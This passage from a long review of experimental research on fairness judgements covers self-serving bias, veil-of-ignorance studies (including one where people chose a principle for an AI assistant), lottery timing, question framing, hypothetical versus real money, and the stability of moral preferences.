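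Of the 24 spectators, 21 split the money equally. Another 36 students were stakeholders, all with the higher rate. After dividing their own pair's money, they unexpectedly had to divide the earnings of two strangers, one of whom had the same high rate.

| Who divided the money | Average share for the better-paid worker |
|---|---|
| Spectators | 50.8% |
| Stakeholders, for themselves | 59.2% |
| The same stakeholders, for a stranger with their rate | 55.8% |

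The last row matters most because these students favoured the better-paid stranger even though they had nothing to gain from it, while people who had never had a stake did not. Konow concludes that many stakeholders had persuaded themselves that the higher rate entitled them to more. One wrote afterwards that they had believed "I was getting more money for a reason".

His theory adds one step to the model from the first section. There, the share m that a person holds to be fair is fixed. Here she can move it away from h, the share she would honestly call fair if she had no stake, but believing something convenient takes effort. Konow leaves the exact shape of this cost open. If it has the same squared form as the penalty for unfairness, with importance κ, her utility is

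V = γy − β(y − m)²/(2X) − κ(m − h)²/(2X)

and she chooses both what to take and what to believe. The best choices are

m = h + γX/κ

y = h + γX/κ + γX/β

So by Konow's averages, a stakeholder dividing 1,000 takes her honest share of 500, plus 58 that she has come to believe is hers and 34 that she knows is not hers.

The students differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Konow's percentages imply that 14 of the 36 divided equally both times. Another 5 took extra for themselves but treated the strangers equally, which is plain selfishness. Another 12 took extra for themselves and also favoured the better-paid stranger, 9 of them by exactly the same amount. The remaining 5 did not fit the theory.

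Some of the 12 may have repeated their first answer because they had explained it in writing a few minutes before and the experimenter knew who they were, so a different division might have looked like an admission that the first was unfair. Konow thinks his estimate is more likely to be too low, because people may drift back towards their honest view once they have no stake. Twelve students is also a small sample. The Norwegian investment experiment, with 96, found no clear sign that people picked principles that favoured them. Konow deliberately gave every stakeholder a pretext for taking more, which may be why so many used one.

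### What information can and cannot undo

A person with a biased view might correct it if she had better information. A 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues tested one way to prompt such a correction, using the same lawsuit and 49 pairs of MBA students. In 23 of the pairs, each student read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in hers. The gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses of the judge's award averaged $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. One of the 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of the other 26.

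The data are too imprecise to support Babcock and colleagues' claim that people who considered the weaknesses in their own case showed no self-serving bias, since the margin of error allows a remaining gap of up to about $17,000. The instruction also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and defendants that judges often award more. A student who believed this would have moved her guess towards the other side's without thinking about her case. The reported gap concerns predictions of the award, so it is unclear how far views about a fair settlement converged.

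Merely telling people about the bias had no effect in an earlier test. They expected the other side to be biased, but seemed to think they were not biased themselves.

The timing of information also matters. In the 2020 experiment *Debiasing preferences over redistribution*, people succeeded or failed at a task and then decided how to redistribute other people's money. Their choices differed in line with their own success or failure. Telling them after the task how much of the result had been due to chance did not reduce this bias. Only full information before the task prevented it. As with the late assignment of roles in the lawsuit, the bias was easier to prevent than to remove.

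These participants were deciding about third parties, so greed cannot directly explain the bias. Valero's *Redistribution and beliefs about the source of income inequality* (2022) offers a better explanation. In her laboratory experiment, people with high incomes attributed inequality to work and those with low incomes to luck, and these beliefs influenced how much redistribution they favoured. Varying how much people stood to gain from deceiving themselves made no detectable difference, and Valero concludes that the beliefs came mainly from overconfidence and a wish to think well of oneself.

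If she is right, removing someone's financial stake will not necessarily remove their bias, and two people can apply the same rule and still disagree about the fair division. A meritocrat who thinks she won through skill will want to keep her winnings, while one who thinks he lost through bad luck will want a share of them. A researcher who recorded only their answers might mistake her for a libertarian and him for an egalitarian.

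### Judging for others first

Konow's students judged first with a stake and then without one, and some of the bias seems to have carried over. If people judged without a stake first, impartiality might carry over instead. In *On the malleability of fairness ideals*, Dengler-Roscher, Montinari and colleagues (2018) had people earn money in a real task and then make two divisions, one between themselves and another participant and one between two other people. When they had a stake, they were more likely to give themselves more than they had earned. Making the impartial decision first reduced this selfishness, but only among people who had never taken part in a similar experiment.

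The result resembles the Norwegian finding that people divide money differently after saying what would be fair. In both cases, it is unclear whether the cause is a new ideal of fairness, a greater weight on fairness or a wish to be consistent.

Experienced participants may already have settled on a way of playing such games, and if so, one more decision would hardly affect them. They may also differ from newcomers in other ways, since people who enjoy these experiments, or the money, are more likely to come back. For either reason, an order effect measured among first-time participants may not hold for the regulars that laboratories and online panels depend on.

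### Three kinds of impartial judge

In theory, asking an outside spectator and using a veil of ignorance both remove self-interest, so they should give the same answer. Aguiar, Becker and Miller tested this with 192 students in Germany (*Whose impartiality?*, 2010).

Three members of a group started with unequal amounts that they had done nothing to earn, such as 0, 20 and 100 points. A decider then divided another 180 points among them. In this example, giving them 100, 80 and 0 leaves everyone with 100. There were three sorts of decider:

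- **Veiled stakeholders** belonged to the group, but did not know which starting amount was theirs.
- **Ideal observers** stood outside the group and always started with 40 points.
- **Impartial spectators** also stood outside it, but had one of the three unequal starting amounts themselves. The idea was that they could better sympathise with people in the same position.

The observers and spectators received a fixed fee, so their decisions could not affect their pay. Observers equalised the final amounts in 68% of their decisions, veiled stakeholders in 57% and spectators in 54%.

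Because the total was fixed, a veiled stakeholder could expect 100 points on average however she divided it, so her choice affected only her risk. An equal division guaranteed her 100 points, while giving everything to one position left her with nothing unless she turned out to hold it. Aguiar and colleagues found that students who described themselves as more willing to take risks chose less equal divisions behind the veil. They found no significant relationship among observers and spectators, and inferred that attitudes to risk explain why veiled stakeholders were less egalitarian.

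The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it appears. The estimated relationship was nearly as strong among spectators (0.14) and observers (0.11) as among veiled stakeholders (0.17). There were 156 veiled stakeholders but only 42 people in each of the other groups, so a similar relationship could easily have reached significance among veiled stakeholders but not in the other groups. If people who face no risk show the same pattern, those who are more willing to take risks may also be more tolerant of inequality.

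Other studies also found that judgements differ between the procedures, but not always in the same direction. In an experiment by Traub and co-authors that Aguiar and colleagues describe, outside umpires minded inequality much less than people who imagined receiving one of the incomes themselves.

The spectators differed from the observers only in having a position of their own. When they divided the money unequally, they favoured the group member whose position they shared. The poorest member received about 20 points more from a spectator with the lowest starting amount than from an observer. This difference was statistically significant, while the corresponding differences for the middle and highest positions were only marginally so. Sympathy with people in their own position seems to have made the spectators less impartial, even though they gained nothing by it.

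Konow has argued that judges should get more information because relevant facts reduce bias and bring people's judgements closer together. This is compatible with the German result if we separate facts about the case from facts about the judge. Knowing how many letters each worker prepared helps a spectator to reward effort, but the fact that she herself started with nothing has no bearing on what the others deserve.

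### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In the largest of these experiments on the veil, people chose a rule for an AI assistant. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each person joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. Each member worked in a separate field, some with many trees and some with few, and the assistant could add to their harvests. Participants believed the other three members were human, but they were computer programs.

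Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant: "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping people in the richer fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Participants in the control group knew their field when they chose. The others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil of ignorance would give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall return. Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off.

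Weidinger and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. If half of the control group chose to help the worst-off, the odds would be 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.6 would then mean odds of 2.6 to 1 behind the veil, so 72% of that group would choose to help.

| Study | Participants | Chose to help the worst-off: veil against control | Stood by their choice: veil against control | Stood by it, behind the veil: fairness reasons against other reasons |
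|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 3. Live game with avatars | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 4. Others known to be programs | 253 | 4.5 | Not significant | – |
| 5. Principles called A and B | 235 | Not significant | Not significant | – |

The first study found the largest effects, but its estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.3 runs from 2.7 to 37.6. The second and third studies had analysis plans fixed in advance and nearly four times as many people, so their smaller effects are more reliable.

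The fourth study helps separate fairness from caution. A purely selfish person behind the veil might choose to help the worst-off as insurance against getting a poor field. When participants knew that the other three were programs, they had nobody to be fair to, yet the veil still led more of them to prioritise the worst-off. Caution or a habit of fairness must explain that choice. But in the versions with supposedly human partners, caution probably doesn't fully explain the choice. Schildberg-Hörisch, whose work Weidinger and colleagues cite, found that people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves.

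Weidinger and colleagues rely on the reasons people gave. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness or equality explained 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation. However, people gave their reasons after choosing. Someone who has just picked a principle described as helping "the most disadvantaged" will naturally call it fair when asked why, whatever her reason was at the time, so the 51.2% partly measures how people describe that choice. The comparison with the control group is more informative. People behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group in four of the five studies, including the one that called the principles only A and B.

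### Standing by a choice once the veil has gone

After the harvest, the researchers assigned everyone a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. This tested *reflective endorsement*, which means standing by an earlier judgement after thinking again with fuller knowledge of one's position. The choices that best tested it came from people who now had a selfish reason to switch. For example, someone with a poor field who had chosen to help the worst-off, and benefited from it, might now have a rich field, where the same principle would give her nothing.

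In the first three studies, people in this situation were more likely to repeat their choice if they had first made it behind the veil. The second study shows where the difference came from:

| Original choice | Repeated it: veil | Repeated it: control |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

The veil of ignorance made people more likely to stick with their choice only if they had chosen to help the worst-off. Those who had chosen the largest harvest abandoned that choice about as readily as the control group did.

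Part of the gap in the first row could arise without the veil changing anyone's mind. People in the control group knew their field when they first chose, so many of those who chose the principle that helped them would have chosen whatever helped them, and they switched when their field changed. Nobody behind the veil could choose that way. But by the same reasoning, people who chose the largest harvest behind the veil should also have stuck with their choice more often than those who chose it in the control group, and they did not. So the veil probably did lead some people to commit to helping the worst-off when they otherwise would not have.

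Among people behind the veil who had a reason to switch, those who had explained their choice in terms of fairness were more likely to repeat it. The odds ratios in the first three studies were 7.6 (confidence interval 1.4 to 51.2), 4.8 and 3.3, based on 27, 96 and 78 people. These people had written down their reason shortly before the second question, so they may just have wanted to be consistent, as may Kurschilgen's participants, who also judged behind a veil.

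People also risked little by standing by their choice, because the extra round was hypothetical. In the third study, the researchers had to exclude 421 of 707 people from this analysis because the order of those people's harvests didn't match the order of their fields.

### Before and after the draw

The judges discussed so far might all have changed their answers because they learned something about themselves. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) found in *When Fair Isn't Fair* that judges with no stake or position also change their answers when they learn something about the outcome.

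Suppose 20 lottery tickets, 10 red and 10 blue, will decide which of two equally deserving households wins a prize. Household A already has all the red tickets, and you distribute the blue ones. Most people give all 10 to household B, so that each household has a 50% chance. Now you learn that the winning ticket is blue, and you may redistribute the blue tickets. If you leave them alone, B is certain to win. Most people now give 5 to each household, so that the chances are again equal.

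Both decisions look fair, but together they favour A. Before the draw, A had a 50% chance of winning with a red ticket. There was also a 50% chance that the winner would be blue, and A then wins half the time. A's overall chance is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

Someone who wanted each household to have an even chance overall has defeated her own purpose.

Andreoni and colleagues ran versions of this with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. The households were real, poor families in Kenya, and the prize was a $10 donation. The starting allocation varied, and participants distributed the remaining 10 of the 20 tickets. Some did this before the draw, and others after learning that the winning ticket was one of their 10, but not which one. The share of decisions that equalised the overall number of tickets was 34 percentage points lower after the draw, and the share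 that divided the 10 tickets evenly was 35 points higher.

The same people also changed their own decisions. When they had distributed the tickets before the draw and then unexpectedly got a chance to revise them, the most common pattern was to equalise the overall chances first and then split the live tickets evenly. Practice did not make this less common. Konow's stakeholders seem to have carried one standard over to the next task, but these people switched back and forth depending on when they had to decide.

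This could be inconsistency or a stable rule. In an example Andreoni and colleagues take from the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children prefers flipping a coin to picking a child. When the loser asks for another flip, she tells him he has had his chance. She judges fairness by the chances the children had at the start, and she keeps to that standard after the flip. A participant who shares her standard but gives in to the loser is inconsistent. Participants who know they would give in should want to make their first decision binding.

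Another participant might follow the rule "whenever luck has made people unequal, make them equal again". If she changes the allocation after the draw, she is applying that rule again, so she should want to keep the freedom to revise.

When participants could choose, about 40% strictly preferred to bind themselves and about 30% preferred to stay flexible. Those who wanted to bind themselves were the least likely to revise, and many may only have wanted to avoid answering twice, while the people most prone to switching tended to prefer flexibility. The preference for binding is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. The researchers also asked some participants to write a complete plan in advance. Many gave both households equal chances and, in the same plan, asked for an even split of the live tickets if one of their own tickets won. They could hardly have been giving in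 to a later temptation, because nothing had happened yet. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that following a simple rule is the most common attitude.

That seems right as a description of what people did, but it doesn't show whether they would defend it. Equal chances at the start and equal treatment of those who can still win are both defensible standards. Applying both to one lottery gives A a 75% chance, and a participant may have accepted this or never noticed it. Andreoni and colleagues do not try to separate these possibilities, but Andersson's method of confronting people with their own conflicts would be a natural way to do so. Only those who changed their plan on seeing the 75% would have made a mistake by their own standards.

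When spectators are asked also matters in the usual spectator experiment, because they decide after a lottery has picked a winner. Someone who then splits the money equally counts as objecting to inequality from luck. The same person might have been content to give both workers an equal chance if asked before the draw.

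## How the form of the question changes the answer

Anyone studying what people consider fair has to choose an *elicitation format*, the form in which people give their answer. They might rate a division, choose between two divisions, name an amount or pay out real money. In the last round of button experiments, spectators left a lottery winner with all the money three times as often when they had a button for it. The format would make no such difference if everyone had a settled fairness ideal and always reported it. Other researchers have changed one feature of the format at a time, and some features matter far more than others.

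### Real and imaginary money

Economists tend to distrust answers about imaginary money because it costs nothing to sound generous. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested this with 1,602 American adults who acted as spectators. Each saw pairs of people described by gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and monthly earnings, and moved a slider to set what each person should earn. One group knew that all the people were invented. The other learned that one of them was real, and that the decision of one randomly chosen respondent would set that person's pay for a month. The researchers had hired this person, who could earn from $500 to $5,700.

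The two groups made almost the same choices. On the five questions everyone answered, the average share going to the first person in the pair differed by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Even for the question with the least precise estimate, the data rule out a shift of more than about $500 a month from one person to the other. People could hardly have taken special care over the real case, because only 5% could identify it when offered $5 to do so.

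The stakes were smaller than they sound, though. The group with the real person had roughly 800 members and only one decision counted, so moving $1,000 from one person to the other changed the real worker's expected pay by at most $1.25.

In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025), 1,195 people in Britain divided £1 with a stranger. Some knew that everyone would be paid, some that one in ten would be, and some that the payment was hypothetical. All three groups gave away about 42% on average, but the hypothetical answers were less spread out, with more people at or near an equal split and fewer giving away everything.

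A replication with 308 people and stakes of £5 had a clearer result. People gave away 31% on average when they were certain to receive the money, 41% when it was hypothetical and 42% when one in ten would be paid. A one-in-ten chance of £5 is worth 50p on average, but people seem to have treated it like hypothetical money.

So imaginary money made no difference to the American spectators but made the British dictators more generous. In the model from the first section, a stakeholder takes more than her fair share only because she wants the money, which may explain the difference. If the money is imaginary, that reason largely disappears, and her answer moves towards her ideal. A spectator never had that reason, so it matters much less whether the money she divides is real.

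If everyone in the £5 game thought half was fair, the average gifts would correspond to a fairness weight (β/γ) of 5.4 with real money and 11.2 with hypothetical money. A researcher who used the hypothetical game to measure how much people will give up for fairness would overestimate it by a factor of two. The hypothetical answers may well be the better guide to what people consider fair, although some people may split the money equally because they think the researcher would approve.

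This explanation does not account for why people dividing imaginary money still kept 59% of it. Perhaps many of them did not believe it was imaginary. Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested this by giving another 299 people one of three instructions for a £5 game in which nobody would be paid. Before deciding, the participants estimated the chance that someone would receive real money.

| Instruction | Average estimate that the money was real | Certain that it was not | Average gift |
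|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine dividing the money | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
| The payment is hypothetical | 30% | Under 30% | £1.64 |
| The money is not real | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

The group that read the word "hypothetical" gave significantly less than the group told that the money was not real (p = 0.01). Most people in the "hypothetical" group thought they might be paid, so this is what we would expect if the chance of payment makes people more self-interested. The "imagine" group fits this explanation less well, because its members thought payment more likely than the other groups did but did not give the least.

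Hypothetical gifts averaged £1.64 here but £2.05 in the replication, which is also odd because the wording was much the same. Asking people how likely they were to be paid may have made them think about the money.

### One division at a time, or two side by side

Suppose you and your neighbour are arguing over how to split the proceeds from a vacant lot between your houses. One settlement gives each of you $500. Another gives you $600 and your neighbour $800. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, found that people's preference between two such settlements depends on whether they see them together or separately.

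Seven years later, Bazerman and Loewenstein reviewed this and similar findings with Christopher Hsee and Sally Blount in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999). The paper reports that when participants saw both settlements, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable. When participants rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal one the higher rating.

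Their explanation is that some features of an option are hard to judge in isolation. A person who sees only the second settlement cannot tell whether $600 is a good result, but she notices at once that her neighbour is getting more. When she sees both settlements, she can tell that insisting on equality would cost her $100 and her neighbour $300.

Hsee tested the explanation by asking students how much they would pay for CD players. One player held 20 discs, and the other held only 5 but had a lower distortion figure, which means better sound. Few people know what a good distortion figure is. Among students who saw only one player, those shown the 20-disc player offered more ($256 against $212), while students who saw both offered more for the better-sounding one ($228 against $204). When Hsee told new participants the range of distortion figures on the market, they offered more for the better-sounding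 player whether they saw one player or both.

The same approach would work for the neighbours. If people knew that such settlements usually gave them between $450 and $600, the $600 offer should look attractive even on its own, and the equal settlement might lose its advantage.

Bazerman and colleagues describe the reversal as a change in the weight people give to how their payoff compares with someone else's. That may be right, but the example cannot distinguish giving fairness less weight from having a different ideal of fairness, because the unequal settlement is better both for a selfish person and for someone who wants the largest total. A participant who sees both options may decide to take the extra $100, or she may notice that the equal settlement would give the two of them $400 less in total.

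A survey that asks people to rate one division at a time will probably find more concern for equality than one that asks them to choose between divisions. People have more information when they compare options side by side, so those answers may seem more considered. But ratings of single options may better predict whether people accept a settlement, since they often have to decide without seeing any alternative.

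### A principle in words and in numbers

Many economists accept the *principle of transfers*, which holds that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the richer person stays richer. In *Measurement of Income Inequality*, Amiel and Cowell (1992) asked students whether they agreed, once in numbers and once in words. The question is about what counts as equal, not what is fair, but anyone who favours equality needs to answer it.

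The numerical question asked which of these two distributions among five people was more unequal:

- A: 1, 4, 7, 10, 13
- B: 1, 5, 6, 10, 13

Students from four countries compared two income distributions, A and B, which differed only in that the middle person in A had given one unit to the second poorest in B. According to the transfer principle, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one in this way reduces inequality, so B must be less unequal. Only 35% of the 1,108 students agreed, and 42% thought that B was *more* unequal. When the question was then put in words, as a transfer from someone with more to someone with less, 60% said that inequality had fallen.

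The majority's answer to the numerical question is not a mistake in arithmetic. Five people form ten pairs, and the transfer changes the income gap in seven of them. Three gaps grow by one unit, including the gap between the poorest person and the next poorest. Three others shrink by one unit, offsetting those increases. The seventh gap, between the two people involved in the transfer, shrinks from 3 to 1.

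The Gini index, the most common measure of inequality, depends on the sum of these gaps. For five people it is

G = sum of the gaps / (25 × average income)

The average income is 7, so the index falls from 60/175 = 0.343 to 58/175 = 0.331. The whole reduction comes from the two people in the transfer. Someone who cares most about how far the poorest person has fallen behind could reasonably say inequality has increased. *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) makes the general point that a smaller gap between two people need not mean less inequality overall.

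Barbara Jancewicz repeated the questionnaire with about 130 students in Warsaw and then interviewed ten, nearly all of whom had given puzzling answers. Her paper, *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, reports similar results, with 38% agreeing with the principle when it was put in numbers and 55% when it was put in words. A student's answer to one version was almost useless for predicting their answer to the other. By her figures, about 61% of the students who accepted the principle in numbers also accepted it in words, as did 51% of those who rejected it in numbers.

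The interviews suggest two reasons. Most interviewees had not noticed that B was the result of a transfer. They saw that the incomes in A rose in even steps and that B broke the pattern. The verbal question made them think of a rich person giving to a poor one, rather than a fairly poor person giving to someone slightly poorer. When Jancewicz pointed out the conflict, they reluctantly changed one answer or the other. One still accepted the principle "except in the case here".

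Seeing more options together helped people avoid another contradiction. The students compared incomes of 5, 8 and 10 with double those incomes (10, 16, 20), and then with the same incomes plus 5 each (10, 13, 15). In Warsaw, 24% said that neither change affected inequality. That implies the two new distributions are equally unequal, although every gap in the first is twice as large as in the second. Jancewicz asked interviewees who had answered this way to rank all three distributions at once, and most then put them at different levels of inequality. Some admitted that they had ticked "the same" when they did not know.

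Changing the topic of a question can change the answer even if the arithmetic stays the same. In *Risk and Inequality Perceptions* (2001), Amiel and Cowell asked 346 students which of two regions would be riskier for a migrant with an even chance of ending up rich or poor there. They compared the answers with those of 236 students who had judged inequality in a questionnaire with the same structure. The rankings depended on whether the question was about risk or inequality. This is a further reason for caution about the veil of ignorance, which turns a distribution into a gamble.

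### Giving, taking away and the word "fair"

In the Warsaw questionnaire, 60% of students said that inequality stays the same if everyone receives the same fixed sum, but only 50% said so if everyone loses that sum, even though the second change just reverses the first. One interviewee knew that logically the answer should be the same, but felt that losing money would strain people's relations with one another.

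Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, tested whether such differences affect who people think should get a public service. They ran a *conjoint* experiment, in which people choose between options whose features are assigned at random. Each of 747 Americans made ten choices between two invented people, who varied in age, race, criminal record, health, occupation, upbringing, politics and number of children. If age made no difference, participants would favour a 70-year-old half the time, so any departure from 50% measures how much age matters.

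Some participants chose who should receive a service, and others chose who should lose it. The service was housing, college tuition, pain relief for Covid patients or a life-saving Covid treatment. Some participants were asked which outcome was "most fair", while the rest read a question without the word "fair". The table gives the p-value for each wording change's effect on the pattern of choices.

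| Service | With or without the word "fair" | Giving or taking away |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition | 0.03 | Under 0.001 |
| Pain relief | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Housing | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Life-saving treatment | 0.48 | 0.11 |

With eight tests, only the effect of giving or taking away tuition is strong enough to be convincing. Hannan and colleagues suggest that people may be more sensitive to wording when less is at stake. That is possible, but each test compares only about 90 people per wording on 24 characteristics at once, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect for housing or the life-saving treatment.

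The type of service made a much clearer difference. Participants favoured 70-year-olds for housing and pain relief, but gave them tuition only about 40% of the time and were also less likely to give them the life-saving treatment. A sensible rule can treat a college course differently from a painkiller, so this variation is hardly a sign of unstable values.

After the ten choices, participants rated how important each characteristic had been to them. For most characteristics, the ratings matched the choices reasonably well. Race and upbringing, for example, ranked low on both. But although people said health had mattered a good deal, especially for the life-saving treatment, it explained little of their choices.

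Hannan and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-knowledge, but it could also result from averaging many people's choices. The conjoint method measures the average effect of a characteristic on choices, while a rating measures how much each person thinks she used it. If some participants favoured the sick because they needed help most, and others favoured the healthy because they had longer to live, health would have mattered to all of them, but their choices would have cancelled out in the average.

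They also conclude that Democrats knew their own reasons better than Republicans did. The rank correlation between ratings and choices was 0.76 for Democrats and 0.55 for Republicans. But each figure is calculated from only eight characteristics, far too few to establish a difference of that size.

### Equal shares of what?

Wording made little difference to who people thought deserved a service, but it can greatly change what they count as an equal share. Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022), in *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, asked 813 Americans about two students, Brian and Max, who had each completed at least 20 tasks. By random assignment, a point was worth 50 cents to Brian and a dollar to Max. A supervisor then gave Brian a bonus of 25 points and Max a bonus of 15, so Brian got more points but Max got more money ($15, compared with $12.50 for Brian).

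Participants rated the bonuses on a scale from −50 (extremely unfair to Brian) to +50 (extremely unfair to Max). Some saw the amounts in one unit only, while others also saw them translated into the other unit afterward.

| | Points shown, or shown first | Money shown, or shown first |
|---|---|---|
| One unit only | +3.4 | −17.6 |
| Both units | −3.4 | −11.1 |

People who saw the bonuses only in points thought on average that they were slightly unfair to Max, while those who saw them only in money thought they were unfair to Brian. Some people may not have converted the points to money. When a translation gave people both units, the gap in average ratings fell from 21 points to 7.8. The remaining gap was between people who had the same information and differed only in which unit they saw first.

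Evers and colleagues found the same pattern when people set amounts themselves. They told 401 participants about two chains of shops that had evaded tax. One made €1,500 a day and had been fined €75,000, or 50 days' profit. The other made €1,000 a day. Participants who set its fine in euros chose €58,646 on average, and those who set it in days of profit chose the equivalent of €45,463. Participants then saw both fines in the other unit and could revise their answers, and the averages moved to €55,303 and €47,980.

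At the end, 61% of these participants said that fines should take profit into account, even if that made the fines unequal in money or time. Evers and colleagues found that the unit still affected the fines in this group, although the group's stated view seems to favour an answer in days, or at least some formula that does not depend on the wording.

They then tested whether people would follow the displayed unit at their own expense. On a university campus, 200 pairs of people took turns throwing bags at a hole in a board. A coin toss decided which player earned 25 cents a point and which earned 50. The lower-paid player then divided a bonus of either $5 or 14 points.

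Splitting the points equally gives each player 7, worth $1.75 to the lower-paid player and $3.50 to the other. Lower-paid players who divided points took 36.9% of the money on average, while those who divided dollars took 56.9%. After the researchers converted the amounts and let them choose again, the figures were 42.2% and 55.8%. One player who had split the points evenly could see that he was giving himself too little, but said "it just feels so wrong to not split the bonus evenly!"

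This is good evidence that people don't just use whichever unit suits them. But as a measure of inconsistency, it has a flaw that the ratings of Brian and Max do not. The $5 bonus is worth the same however the players divide it, but the 14 points are worth $3.50 if the lower-paid player keeps them all and $7 if the other player gets them. Someone who cares about both equality and the total could sensibly take a smaller share of the points than of the dollars. Evers and colleagues reply that such a person should have given away even more after seeing the translation, whereas most of the movement was the other way. That is a fair answer to the idea that wanting the largest total explains the whole effect, but it could still explain some of the gap that remained.

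The results make most sense if people firmly believe that equal work deserves equal rewards and similar offences deserve similar punishments, but have no firm view about whether to count in money, points or days. They therefore tend to use the unit they are shown. Depending on the study, between 36% and 74% of participants who saw a translation into the other unit kept their first answer. Of the rest, some made a small adjustment and others switched to full equality in the other unit.

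The people whom Messick and Sentis asked about fair pay also seem to have had a rule that didn't specify whether to equalise total pay or the hourly rate. Their own interest determined which they chose, whereas in these experiments the researcher's choice of unit determined what people equalised.

Politicians could also use this effect. In the last experiment, people judged a plan in Luxembourg to fine speeding drivers 20% of their monthly income. They found it more acceptable if they first read that the fine replaced six days in jail and matched the wages a driver would have lost (10.2 on a scale from −50 to +50, versus 1.1 without this information). The evidence is modest (p = 0.043), and the longer description also gave a reason for the size of the fine, so the change of unit may not explain the whole difference.

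### Answers that survive a change of question

Some judgements changed little with the form of the question. Amiel and Cowell's students compared a society with incomes of 5, 8 and 10 to one twice the size, in which two people had each of those incomes. 58% said that inequality was the same when the question used numbers, and 66% when it used words. Unlike the principle of transfers, this idea had majority support in both formats, and it did in Warsaw too.

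In the conjoint experiment, participants favoured people with children and people without a criminal record for all four services. For tuition, they favoured parents more strongly when the question used the word "fair", but they also favoured them without it.

Hufe and Weishaar's spectators let working hours and education affect what someone should earn, whether or not one of the people was real. About 2% divided the money nearly equally in every case, with at most one exception, and about 9% consistently left the original earnings nearly unchanged. The other 89% adjusted their answers to the people described.

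Those percentages depend heavily on the format. An earlier study of American spectators by Almås and co-authors, which Hufe and Weishaar cite for comparison, used the standard design with two workers and classified 15% as egalitarians and 29% as libertarians. Hufe and Weishaar described six characteristics of each person, and they counted someone as an egalitarian or a libertarian only if that person followed the rule in at least five cases with at most one exception, or in four out of five in the shortest version. Even when they allowed two exceptions and a wider margin of error, they found only 8% egalitarians and 22% libertarians. The finding that most Americans think both effort and circumstances matter is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how many are libertarians.

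## What a changed answer shows

Suppose a spectator says on Monday that a worker who won a lottery should split the money equally with the worker who lost, and on Tuesday that the winner should keep it all. Nobody has told her anything new about the two workers. She may have changed her mind about what is fair, but some other possible explanations have nothing to do with her values.

| Explanation | What happened | How to recognise it |
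|---|---|---|
| Random error | Her view stayed the same, but one of her answers failed to match it | People change their answers about as often when nothing about the question changes |
| Demand effect | She guessed what the researchers wanted | Answers follow a hint about the researchers' wishes, whichever way the hint points |
| Better computation | She worked out what her rule requires | Doing the calculation for her has the same effect |
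| Shift of attention | A different one of her values came to mind | The difference disappears once everyone has all the considerations in view |
| Construction on the spot | She had no view and formed one while answering | The difference remains even then, and depends on what she considered first |

Several of these can be true at once, and few experiments can rule out more than one or two of them.

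### Random error

The simplest way to measure random error is to ask people the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking participants which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work after the transplant and their weight. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 choices over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

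On the pairs with an obvious answer, people stuck to the same choice about 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual choice 10.3% to 14.2% of the time. (The abstract gives 10–18%, but the tables give the narrower range.) Only 5 of the 52 people analysed in the larger study were perfectly consistent. For the least stable pair, we can estimate from the average and spread that two answers by the same person would disagree about one time in five.

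Haste did not predict the changes. Answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than the rest, and on the divisive pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients did not matter much either, since answers to one pair that differed in all five respects were 99% stable.

Close calls did predict changed answers. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each characteristic, then calculated a priority score for every patient. On the divisive pairs, people were less consistent when the two patients' scores were close (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this link is automatic because the repeated pairs also went into the estimates. If someone kept switching between two patients, the model would score them about equally. Still, the slower answers also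 suggest that people changed their answers when the choice was close.

As Boerstler and colleagues note, a person who is torn between two patients, or indifferent, can choose each of them some of the time without making an error. Their figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on how often people answered against a settled view.

They also report that people agreed with themselves only a little more than with one another. Models fitted to two separate sessions from the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of possible pairs of patients, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. But people are probably a good deal more consistent than this comparison implies, because a model of one session learns from at most 60 choices, whereas the models used to compare different people each learned from all of a person's sessions. Even for an imaginary person who always followed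 a fixed rule, models of single sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time.

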